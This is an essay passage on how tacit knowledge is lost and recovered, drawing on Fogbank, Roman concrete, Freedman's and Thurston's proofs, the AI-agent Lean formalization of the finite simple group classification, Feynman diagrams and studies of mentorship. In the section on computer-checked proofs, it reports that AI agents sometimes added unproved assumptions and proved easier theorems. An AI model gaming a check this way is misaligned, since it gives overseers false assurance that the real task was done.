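
The gap between these rates matters a lot. If each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20 per cent, a common figure in manufacturing, a factory that loses 4 per cent of its experience a month would need about 17 per cent more labour per unit after a year's stoppage. One that loses 25 per cent a month would need about three times as much as before. The lower rate is more believable, partly because two studies of very different products roughly agree on it. The method also counts anything else that lowers productivity after a busy period as forgetting, which tends to inflate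 the estimate.

Even at a loss of 4 per cent a month, less than 1 per cent of the original experience would remain after ten years, and the gap in Fogbank production was longer than that. But the formula can't safely be applied to such a long gap, because its data come from the shipyards and Lockheed, which kept producing.

These rates combine the effects of skills fading from disuse and people leaving. Argote and colleagues found no effect of staff turnover in the shipyards, possibly because the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. At Lockheed the two causes are hard to separate, because the company laid people off when it cut production. David and Brachet (2011) made the clearest attempt to separate them in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, using records of individual ambulance workers. They found that turnover caused about twice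 as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills.

Ambulance crews get regular practice, so disuse may well matter more for a technique that a field needs only once in ten years. Distinguishing disuse from departure is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Training a second person protects against departure, but if neither person uses the technique, both will get worse at it. Protecting against disuse means doing the work now and then even when nobody needs the result, which is roughly what NNSA paid for when it kept its assembly technicians on standby.

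### Stradivari's violins and Roman concrete

Popular accounts of lost knowledge rely on a few older examples that are less straightforward than Fogbank. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on tacit knowledge, mentions the varnish on Stradivarius violins as something whose importance neither teacher nor pupil recognised. It offers no evidence for this, and research suggests otherwise. In *The Nature of the Extraordinary Finish of Stradivari's Instruments* (2010), Echard, Bertrand and colleagues analysed the varnish on five of his instruments and found oil, resin and pigments that any painter of the period could have bought.

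The quality of Stradivari's violins may not have been lost. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues asked ten well-known soloists to try twelve violins while wearing dark goggles. Six of the ten chose a new violin when asked which they would take on tour in place of their own, and the soloists could not reliably tell old from new. The old violins have had three centuries of wear and repair, so the test can't show how they sounded when Stradivari sold them. But the new violins were good ones, and the result suggests that the best modern makers can match the old instruments as they are now. Stradivari's exact working methods disappeared with his workshop, but the ability to make a violin of that quality either survived or has come back.

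Some Roman harbour walls and domes made of concrete have lasted two thousand years. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote that builders should mix lime with water before adding it to the other ingredients. Roman concrete is also full of small white lumps of lime, which researchers long dismissed as a sign of careless mixing. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues argued in *Hot mixing* (2023) that the lumps formed because builders added quicklime, which is lime that has not yet reacted with water, directly to the mix. When a crack opens, water dissolves some of the lime, which then hardens again and fills the gap. The team made concrete this way, cracked it and ran water through it. The cracks sealed within two weeks, while cracks in concrete made without quicklime did not seal.

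The case of Roman concrete looks a lot like Fogbank. In both, the written recipe left out something important, which later experts mistook for a defect. No one knows whether the Romans understood what the lumps in their concrete did. It is easy to exaggerate how good the material was, though, because the Roman buildings people admire are the ones that didn't fall down. Modern concrete also sets faster and usually has to protect steel bars, which Roman builders did not use. Engineers would mostly be content to copy Roman concrete's ability to repair itself without reviving the material.

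### What made these techniques hard to recover

In the clearest cases, the work had stopped completely before anyone tried to revive it, so people could no longer learn what mattered in the usual way, by changing something and seeing whether the product got worse. The skilled workers had also scattered at about the same time, because they had all depended on the same plant or programme. A truck factor of fifty would not have protected Fogbank, since one decision ended the work of everyone who made it. The Polar Inuit may have lost their kayaks similarly quickly, if disease was the cause.

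Usually, nobody had recognised the missing step as a step. This is certain for Fogbank and likely for Roman concrete. It is only partly true of the F-1, whose builders knew that welding took skill but had no reason to write down how they did it. Known but unrecorded skills are easier to recover because successors know what they are looking for.

All the successful recoveries depended on a surviving physical object, such as a pilot plant, an engine in storage or a piece of Roman wall. The engineers could test their ideas against it and find out that the written account was incomplete. They also had a customer willing to pay, which for Fogbank was the American military. These cases are probably more encouraging than typical ones, because people investigate a lost technique only when somebody wants it back and enough remains to work with. A small research field that loses a way of choosing problems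 or constructing proofs may have only the finished papers, which leave out most of the failed attempts that would show how its members worked.

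## What writing and recording can preserve

Mathematicians have come close to losing some of their own published proofs, even though mathematics ought to be the easiest subject to preserve in writing. A proof requires no physical skill or special materials, and a reader who doubts a step can check it without visiting anybody. The limits of writing therefore can't all come from the physical skills that gave the laser builders so much trouble.

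### Foliations and three-manifolds

William Thurston, an American mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1982, saw researchers leave one of his subjects while another flourished. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he attributed much of the difference to how he had presented his work.

Foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book, were a popular subject when Thurston began studying them as a graduate student. He quickly proved several major theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Mathematicians left the field, graduate students stopped studying it, and Thurston moved on as well.

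He thought his papers had discouraged people because they were in the usual terse style and relied on background that the young field had never standardised. He thought the field still had good problems. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject and get credit for theorems of their own. He believed that by 1994 few mathematicians understood anything close to what experts had known at the field's height, although the most important theorems were in print. Some parts of the theory were still thriving, but the rest sounds a lot like what Burja calls a dead tradition.

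Thurston next studied three-manifolds, spaces in which every small region looks like ordinary three-dimensional space. He conjectured that they all have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved this for a large class of them. Few topologists knew the geometry involved, so this time he concentrated on the background. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers ran seminars on the notes, and typically wrote back that the notes were beautiful but the seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

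Thurston also explained the proof in person. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture, and for other parts the reverse was true. He was slow to publish proofs, which left other people room to find their own. By 1994 quite a few mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject. Thurston concluded that they had mostly needed to learn his ways of thinking, and that his particular proof mattered less. That judgment has held up well, since Grigori Perelman later proved the full conjecture by a very different method.

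This is one person's account of two fields. Thurston made two changes at once, explaining more and leaving more theorems for others, so it is hard to say which kept people in the field. He also had a stake in the argument, because the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics and his proof never appeared in full. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the ultimate goal of proof in the written record.

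Thurston explained why proofs are hard to learn from papers. A mathematician can often explain the idea of a proof to someone in the same subfield in minutes, using gestures, sketches and questions. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. Specialists manage by recognising the familiar idea behind each stretch of formulas. Newcomers read the formulas more literally, and over time what is easy to write down tends to replace the thinking behind it.

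### Freedman's proof

The American topologist Michael Freedman worked almost alone from 1974 to 1981 on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any four-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in certain basic ways is equivalent to one. To prove it, he needed a way to pull apart two surfaces whose crossings cancel out when each crossing counts as +1 or −1. In higher dimensions, mathematicians do this by finding a flat disc between the surfaces and sliding one surface across it.

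In four dimensions, the disc may cross itself. A second disc can remove that crossing, but it may cross itself too, and so on forever. In the 1970s, Andrew Casson showed that the resulting infinite stack of discs is loosely equivalent to an ordinary disc. Freedman proved the stricter equivalence that the conjecture required, which is the core of the disc embedding theorem. He built both objects almost entirely from the same pieces, then showed that the remaining gaps made no difference.

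According to Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021), Freedman presented the proof to about ten leading mathematicians over two evenings in August 1981 and left them bewildered. His mentor, Robert Edwards, talked with him for two more days and soon saw that it worked. A journal then sent Edwards the 50-page manuscript to review. He was writing a page of notes for every page of proof, and eventually told the editors that the paper was correct, although he had not had time to check it fully. They published it in 1982 with typos and many missing steps.

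Freedman and Quinn's book *Topology of 4-Manifolds* followed in 1990. The publisher said the basic material should be accessible to most graduate students, but almost nobody had the background it assumed. Quinn, who did most of the writing, later argued with Thurston in favour of written proofs, but his commitment to them evidently didn't make it easy for him to see what background a newcomer would lack.

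People could still learn the proof from Freedman or from someone who already understood it. Others assumed it was correct without understanding it, and used it to prove further theorems. But fewer young mathematicians chose to work with it, and Freedman sympathised, since it isn't very satisfying to work in an area without understanding its fundamental theorem. Eventually, he said, nobody under 40 knew the proof.

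Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, organised an effort to save it. In 2013 Freedman lectured for a semester by video link to 50 young mathematicians. Stefan Behrens led the work of turning the lectures into notes, and in 2016 he, Mark Powell and others lectured from the notes and began to fill in more details. The resulting book, *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, came out in 2021 and is nearly 500 pages long. Its 20 contributors corrected a handful of errors in Freedman's 1982 article, taught the older techniques he had relied on, and put summaries before the full details.

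Writing the proof down took eight years, about ten times as many pages as the original, and people who had recently learned the proof themselves. They were lucky that Freedman, who was only about 30 in 1981, was still there to explain it at 62. Several of them later used his methods in new research, which is a good sign for the field, but it doesn't show that someone with no contact with the group could learn the proof from the book alone.

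### The enormous theorem

Freedman's proof was mostly one person's work, whereas about a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

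Hardly anyone could check all of that, and in *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) treat the project as a chance to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. The trust was sometimes premature. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004 with 1,221 pages, and other mathematicians later repaired a smaller omission.

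Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun a second-generation proof, which reorganises the argument in a single series of books. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the others continued with new collaborators. The tenth volume appeared in 2023. In August 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues described the programme in *FormaTheoria* as continuing and still a major undertaking. Its senior members have long worked on the classification, and Solomon published one of the theories used in it in 1976.

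On 26 October 2026, before the books were finished, the company Axiom released a complete proof of the classification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of AI agents, directed by mathematicians and engineers, wrote it in 24 days. It has 43.1 million lines, of which about 1.2 million came from Nie and colleagues' project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it follows the first-generation proof. So although it settles whether the classification is correct, it doesn't provide the more coherent account that the books are supposed to give human readers.

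Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, an important tool in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof was flawed. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the project, reports that John Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads to simple groups in the same family. The agents found that starting from PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family.

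Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the key idea for a new route came from Solomon's 1976 theory. The agents then proved a new theorem to complete the argument. It clearly helped that people who had worked on the original classification were still available when the flaw was found. It is harder to judge how much this helped, because Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

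### What a computer-checked proof preserves

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The main benefit for a small field is that the result no longer depends on anyone's reputation or memory. Unlike the Glasgow physicists with their sapphire, successors who have a formal proof don't have to take the result on trust. They can also trace which earlier results each step uses, including steps that the original authors thought too obvious to write down.

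Thurston thought formal proofs were worth pursuing but not yet feasible. He argued that mathematicians would have to rewrite all the old papers they relied on and agree on compatible definitions. He was right about the kind of work involved, since Nie and colleagues list clashes between their sources' definitions and conventions among their four main difficulties. But AI agents can now do most of this work.

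People still have to check that the computer has proved the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives the example of someone writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

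Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Early in Axiom's project, agents sometimes added an unproved assumption to a theorem and then proved the easier version, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions. The final statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

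Formal proofs can also be too long for anyone to read. Axiom's proof would take about four years to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. Even checking a proof by computer may require a powerful machine. The same blogger ran out of memory while checking a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only with a machine that had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A field that relies on such a proof will have to preserve the files and keep the software working.

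The formal version of a proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the formal version in Lean and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but a student can't use it to check whether the written reasoning is sound.

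Ways of thinking are even harder to preserve in this form. Thurston listed several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He noted that the differences between them start to vanish when people turn them into formal definitions. A formal proof can also omit why anyone wanted the theorem, which approaches failed and what to try next. Its writers can explain these in comments, but Lean doesn't require them to.

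Freedman's case suggests that the omission matters. Topologists were already willing to use his theorem without understanding it, and research on its proof withered anyway. A computer check in 1990 would have removed any doubt that the proof was correct, but it probably wouldn't have taught anyone Freedman's techniques. After AI verified a century-old hypothesis, Brumfiel (2026) similarly asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever actually understand it.

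### Reporting how hard a result was

Experimenters have nothing like Lean, so a stranger who fails to repeat a result can't easily tell whose fault it is. Collins proposed that papers include a "second order measure of skill", a rough record of how hard the work was at first and how hard it still is. His model wording describes a first success that took about 17 months and 165 runs of around a day each. It then says that a new sample now takes about 7 runs, ranging from roughly 1 to 13, of 2 hours each.

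These figures would help a stranger decide when to give up. As a crude model, suppose that a beginner has a 1 in 165 chance of success on each run and a skilled experimenter has a 1 in 7 chance. The probability of twenty failures in a row is then

(164/165)²⁰ = 0.89 for the beginner

(6/7)²⁰ = 0.05 for the skilled experimenter

After twenty failures, the beginner would know almost nothing more about whether the result is real, while the skilled experimenter should start to suspect the sample. The Glasgow group tried twenty suspensions on the crystal that turned out to be poor. The beginner would need about 490 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real beginners should do better because they learn from their failures, and one group's first success is a shaky estimate of anyone else's chances. Still, knowing whether to expect ten failures or several hundred is useful, especially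 if nobody is left to ask.

The measure would take only a few lines of a paper, but Collins conceded that, under current conventions, admitting to so many failures would look like weakness. The measure also doesn't tell readers how to do the experiment, so it helps only if the rest of the record is good enough to learn from. Mathematicians could report something similar. Thurston's readers told him that one section had taken them three weeks, and he could have passed that measure of its difficulty on to the next seminar.

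### Notebooks, films and exit interviews

A failure log lists the attempts that didn't work and what was different about each. The Glasgow and Moscow groups both found their own notebooks useful during the sapphire work. An outsider would probably get less out of them, because a log contains only what somebody thought worth writing down. The two breast-cancer laboratories, for example, might well have left out their stirring speed.

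Film captures some details that a log leaves out, because the expert doesn't have to decide which ones to mention. It could have shown the stirring speed, the length of Checkhov's thread and the frame that held the laser's capacitor. Viewers still have to notice the detail that matters, which is much easier if they also have a film of a failed attempt.

Skills that depend on touch are harder to film. A Glasgow experimenter judged the amount of grease partly by looking at the band it left on the crystal, but described this as having "a feel for what's enough". Photographs of good and bad bands might teach some of that judgment, but they would help less with the clamp, which needed repeated tiny adjustments. Viewers also can't ask a film questions, and Freedman's lectures needed years of further work before a stranger could use them.

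Nuclear and space agencies often interview experienced staff before or after they retire. These interviews are good for collecting tricks that experts never bothered to write down and for recording who knows what. They are less reliable for skills that experts can't describe, and they can't reveal things the experts never knew, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

The interviewer also has to guess which questions a successor will have years later. The Fogbank and F-1 work provides little evidence that recorded interviews are enough. NASA's young engineers could question the veterans after taking an engine apart, when they knew what puzzled them. An agency should probably let the successor try the job before conducting the interview. It should judge the result by whether the successor can do the work, not by the number of interviews on file.

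### Which records suit which knowledge

Most of Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge can be recorded at least in part, but they need different records.

| Kind | Most useful records | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Full protocols, failure logs, exit interviews | The expert has to be willing to share |
| Mismatched salience | Notes by a newcomer, film of the whole procedure | An expert writing alone has to guess what readers lack |
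| Ostensive | Film, labelled examples of good and bad results | Pressure, texture and other things people learn by touch |
| Unrecognized | Detailed logs, film and stored samples | These help only when someone has a failure to compare with a success |
| Uncognized | None that works on its own | Learners need practice among people who have the ability |

Formal proofs can expose unrecognized assumptions without any comparison, because the proof assistant Lean rejects a step with a missing condition even if every expert has overlooked it. Formalization revealed Walter's mistake this way after forty years. But it is possible only for work that can be stated as theorems.

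Any kind of record benefits greatly if a newcomer can question the expert while making it. Thurston learned from his readers where his notes were too thin, and the 2021 book was written by people who had needed to understand Freedman's proof for themselves. Collins compares the process to anthropology, in which people can't describe what they take for granted until an outsider finds it strange. Newcomers soon take the same things for granted once they master a method, so they should start writing in the first months, and the expert should correct the drafts.

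Waiting to write methods down can help, because a field that records everything early will waste effort on methods it soon drops. Freedman's successors benefited from thirty years of hindsight. But waiting works only if the expert is still alive and interested. Thurston, who died in 2012, admitted in 1994 that he had presented several projects to other mathematicians badly or not at all.

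## What apprenticeship passes on

Students who spend a few years working next to an expert learn much of what written records leave out. They see the expert drop a promising problem or distrust a result that looks fine, while readers of the eventual paper see only the choices that worked out. Students also try the work themselves while the expert corrects them, so the expert doesn't have to foresee every mistake a reader might make.

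Over time, students also learn when work is good enough, as the Glasgow physicists did when they learned how many repetitions Checkhov wanted before he believed a measurement. They meet the expert's colleagues too, who often know things the expert doesn't. Before the Second World War, young American theorists usually went to Europe for this kind of training. The historian David Kaiser recounts in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) that the physicist I. I. Rabi said they could learn "the music" of research, and not just "the libretto", only in Europe.

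### How Feynman diagrams spread

Theoretical physicists work mostly with pen and paper, so they might be able to learn new methods from journals. Kaiser studied a method that had good printed instructions almost from the start.

In the 1940s, physicists calculating how electrons affect one another had to add up a term for every way electrons can exchange photons, the particles of light. Each extra photon makes a term roughly 137 times smaller, so in principle the first few terms are enough. But the number of terms grew quickly, many came out infinite, and it was easy to lose one in pages of algebra. Richard Feynman drew a diagram for each possibility. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, for example, which gives nine diagrams. Each line and junction stands for a mathematical factor, so a physicist can draw all the diagrams, write down the factors for each and work through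 them one at a time.

Feynman presented his diagrams at a meeting of 28 theorists in spring 1948, and nobody seemed to follow. Hans Bethe, a senior colleague and a world expert on the subject, repeatedly asked for coaching. Robert Marshak, who had been at the meeting, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had talked with Feynman for months, published step-by-step rules in 1949. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers were still exchanging long letters about why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation.

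The diagrams spread mainly from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Dyson arrived in the autumn of 1948. A new building was late, so Dyson and 11 other young theorists shared one office for much of that term. Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams and organised joint calculations. They then took jobs at universities around the country and taught the diagrams to their own students.

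Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs, and the students and colleagues they had trained, wrote more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the other authors had dealt with Feynman directly. More than 80 per cent of the 114 were students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams, and older physicists rarely took them up. Bethe's and Marshak's difficulties suggest that knowing Feynman wasn't enough without time to practise.

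These figures don't prove that nobody could have learned from print. Most young theorists in the subject probably met a user whether or not they needed to, and those who never did may have preferred other problems. People who wanted to learn and couldn't are better evidence. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson taught, had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to choose another dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network was there to help.

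Students also picked up their teachers' habits. Diagrams by students at Cornell came to look more like one another and less like those drawn at Columbia or Rochester. Norman Kroll's students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules, while Geoffrey Chew's group in Berkeley largely dismissed them and tried to build a new theory of nuclear particles from the diagrams themselves. A few years of teaching had produced several versions of the method, each suited to the problems its teachers cared about.

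### Treating the diagrams as an epidemic

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted models of infectious disease to the number of authors using the diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. Kaiser was a co-author and supplied much of the data. In the simplest model, while most people have yet to learn the method, each user wins over β others a year. Users stop at a rate of γ + μ a year, so the average user is active for 1/(γ + μ) years. The number of people that one user eventually wins over is then

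R₀ = β / (γ + μ)

In the best fit for the United States, each user won over about 0.53 people a year for about 22 years, which gives an R₀ of 12. The team's other models add a period of learning, then sceptics and repeated contact with users.

| Model | R₀, United States | R₀, Japan | R₀, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| Learning period | 38 | 150 | 53 |
| Learning period, sceptics and repeated contact | 18 | 75 | 19 |

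Japan ranks first in every model. Physicists there had already developed similar methods, and in 1948 they had founded a group for particle theorists with its own newsletter. The numbers are very uncertain because they depend heavily on the choice of model and on how many years people keep using the diagrams, which nobody can determine from six years of data (eight for the Soviet Union). In the second model, Japanese physicists learned the diagrams in five or six months. The team thought this was too short, since most of the authors were graduate students who had trained for years.

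In the third model, which fits the data best overall, people learn faster if they keep meeting people who use the diagrams. That agrees with the historical record. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in the three countries in which physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Soviet physicists, whom the Cold War had cut off from their American colleagues, took up the diagrams quickly only after long visits resumed in the mid-1950s. But they had faced another obstacle besides isolation, because the influential physicist Lev Landau disliked the diagrams and had refused to let anyone discuss them in his Moscow seminar.

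R₀ here corresponds to the average number of successors in the model of research lineages. A lineage in which each expert trains 12 others on average will practically never die out. By 1953 Feynman was working almost entirely on superfluids and Dyson had also changed subject, but the method kept spreading without them. However, American physics had room for all these successors because, unlike a field with a fixed number of posts, it was growing fast, with graduate enrolment doubling about every six years.

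### Students whose professors were dismissed

Kaiser traced how one technique travelled, but that work can't measure how much difference a good teacher makes. Comparing the students of strong and weak professors can't measure this either, because able students seek out the best departments and might have done well anywhere.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, addressed this problem by using the Nazi dismissals, this time to study students. The data cover all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Of the 224 mathematics professors in post at the start of 1933, 41 lost their jobs within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing, he replied that "there is really none any more". Most of the dismissed professors soon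 left Germany, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially.

Waldinger rated each professor by how often later authors cited the papers the professor had published between 1925 and 1932, and rated each department by the average rating of the professors still there. The dismissed professors were 18 per cent of all professors but accounted for 47 per cent of these citations. Waldinger then used a difference-in-differences comparison of departments that had and hadn't lost people to remove the effect of lasting differences between them, such as Göttingen's appeal to talented students.

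| Student outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and selection is unlikely to explain all of them, since the students hadn't chosen to lose their professors. Selection may still explain some of the effects, because German students often changed university, and the best of those who hadn't started a dissertation may have avoided the damaged departments after 1933.

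According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals did most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited. This fits the idea that close supervision passes on something valuable, but these students may also have lost a persuasive reference from a well-known supervisor. References probably matter more for getting a professorship than for being cited decades later, so the effect on citations is better evidence that teaching mattered.

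### Mentors who later won prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors with similar records on 11 measures, including papers, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Of the prizewinner's students, they counted only those who graduated before the prize, reasoning that mentors with equal records would have attracted equally able students.

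The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. They fell to 2.1 and 1.4 when the team controlled for other differences, such as the student's citations and number of co-authors. These adjusted figures may be too low, because a good mentor probably helps students get cited, and the adjustment removes that benefit.

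They may also be too high if ambitious students can recognise an exceptional mentor before prize committees do. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* summarises the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Most had been quite selective about their mentor, and many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won.

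Ma and colleagues have some evidence that the future prizewinners' students were not simply more talented than the other students. Both groups got first jobs at universities of almost the same rank. The future prizewinners' students then started more slowly, with about 28 citations a year against 37, and overtook the others about ten years after graduating. More talented students should have led from the beginning. But some of the mentors had won prizes by the time their students moved ahead, so part of the students' later success could have come from the mentors' fame. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research suggesting that major honours tend to stay within narrow networks of teachers and students.

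Waldinger's evidence for teaching is therefore stronger, although it comes from one subject and an extreme event. Together, the two studies make it likely that good students explain only part of the pattern. Neither study measured tacit knowledge. Ma and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation, giving examples such as choosing problems, framing questions and answering reviewers, and suggest that future research measure it directly.

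In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more than graduate mentors for the researchers' success, and researchers did better when they combined what their two mentors knew. Selection may explain part of this, since postdoctoral mentors can choose people who have already done well. But the result fits the history of Feynman diagrams, which physicists from many universities learned during short stays in Princeton.

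### Students who leave their mentor's topic

In Ma and colleagues' data, the most successful students worked on topics their mentors had not studied and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This might surprise many mentors, since the 62 highly productive mentors in an older study overwhelmingly named as their most successful students those whose careers were essentially identical to their own.

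The finding is a correlation, and more talented students may find it easier to work independently of their mentors. Prize committees may also be reluctant to honour work that looks like the mentor's. Brian Uzzi, one of the study's authors, told Kellogg Insight that students should use their mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground. This is plausible for research taste, since the ability to tell good problems from bad ones may well carry over to a neighbouring topic.

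A technique that only the mentor's topic requires won't carry over in the same way. Suppose the last two experts in a method train three students each, and all six leave for other topics and win prizes. Both experts would count as outstanding mentors in this kind of study, but the method would disappear when they retired. Leaving may therefore be best for the students but bad for the survival of a small speciality. To keep the method, the field would have to make staying attractive to at least some of them, most obviously by offering jobs.

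### Invariant theory

The usual example of a field with too few successors is invariant theory, a branch of algebra. Rotating the axes of a graph changes the coefficients in ax² + bxy + cy² but not the value of b² − 4ac, which is called an invariant for that reason. In the nineteenth century, Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in Britain and Paul Gordan in Germany looked for the invariants of more complicated expressions, often through enormous hand calculations. Emmy Noether, who wrote her dissertation under Gordan, worked out 331 of them.

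Gordan proved that for expressions in two variables, a finite list of invariants is always enough to generate all the rest. Around 1890 Hilbert proved a similar result for any number of variables, using a general argument that avoided the calculations. In the familiar story, Hilbert ended the subject by solving its main problem.

Charles Fisher thought this explanation left out the people involved. *The death of a mathematical theory* (Fisher, 1966) describes the decline of invariant theory, and *The Last Invariant Theorists* (Fisher, 1967) follows the careers of its specialists in Britain, the United States and Germany. A mathematics professorship often passed to someone with completely different interests, so even a secure post did little to keep a speciality going. Fisher observed that scientists usually expect good work to attract attention by itself, and that they notice the need to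 train successors only when a speciality is rising, declining or under attack.

Fisher also mentioned mathematical logic, which survived the loss of its main goal. Hilbert and his students had hoped to prove that mathematics is consistent and complete, and Kurt Gödel showed that they couldn't. They kept working in the field because it still had many open questions and people to work on them. Fewer people wanted to look for the next questions in invariant theory.

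Mathematicians disagreed about whether invariant theory had died. Some thought it unimportant or too computational, while others went on working in it. Fisher argued that an outsider who judged the theory by these criteria would only be taking sides, and that in practice the argument ends when one of the groups disappears. A reviewer of Fisher's 1966 paper complained that it contained no sociology, which Fisher had left for the sequel, and that it misunderstood the mathematics in many essential points. The title of Parshall (1990), *The One-Hundredth Anniversary of the Death of Invariant Theory?*, presents the death as a question.

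The theory had already begun to revive when Fisher wrote. Hermann Weyl's 1939 book *The Classical Groups* recast it in more modern terms and brought mathematicians back to it. In 1965, a year before Fisher's first paper, David Mumford used ideas from an 1893 article by Hilbert to develop a new branch, geometric invariant theory.

Although the field had largely abandoned the subject, people could return to it because its central ideas were in print. This case gives more reason to trust written records than the near loss of Freedman's proof does. But Weyl and Mumford wanted the old theory's ideas for their own purposes and didn't need to calculate as Gordan had, so their success isn't evidence that his skill at calculation could have been recovered from his papers.

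### The costs of apprenticeship

Apprenticeship takes years. The German students Waldinger studied typically spent about three years on a dissertation after four or five years of courses. An expert who will leave within a year can't train anyone that way, and can at best pass on the most urgent parts of what they know to somebody who already knows the field.

Apprenticeship also takes a lot of the mentor's time. Ma and colleagues found that students did worse if their mentor had more students, or if they came later among the mentor's students, and took this as a sign that the mentor's attention matters. If a small field doubles the number of students per expert, each student will probably learn somewhat less.

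Students can learn a method without learning where it stops working. Feynman's diagrams suited electrons because each extra photon made a term's contribution smaller by a factor of about 1/137. The forces between nuclear particles are far stronger, and the corresponding factor was somewhere between 7 and 57, so later terms were larger than earlier ones. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation about nuclear particles that used the diagrams. Even so, more than half of the *Physical Review* articles that used them between 1949 and 1954 were about nuclear topics.

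Not all of these articles were mistaken, since some physicists used the diagrams only to classify reactions or make rough comparisons. But the Princeton postdocs often set homework that required students only to draw the diagrams, which gave them little practice in asking whether the method applied. Physicists didn't find a sound way to use the method for strong nuclear forces until 1973. By then, theorists had been drawing the diagrams for a generation without a theory to justify them, which looks rather like one of Burja's dead traditions. Still, the habit meant that many people could use the diagrams when a suitable theory arrived, which is a reason not to dismiss such traditions too quickly.

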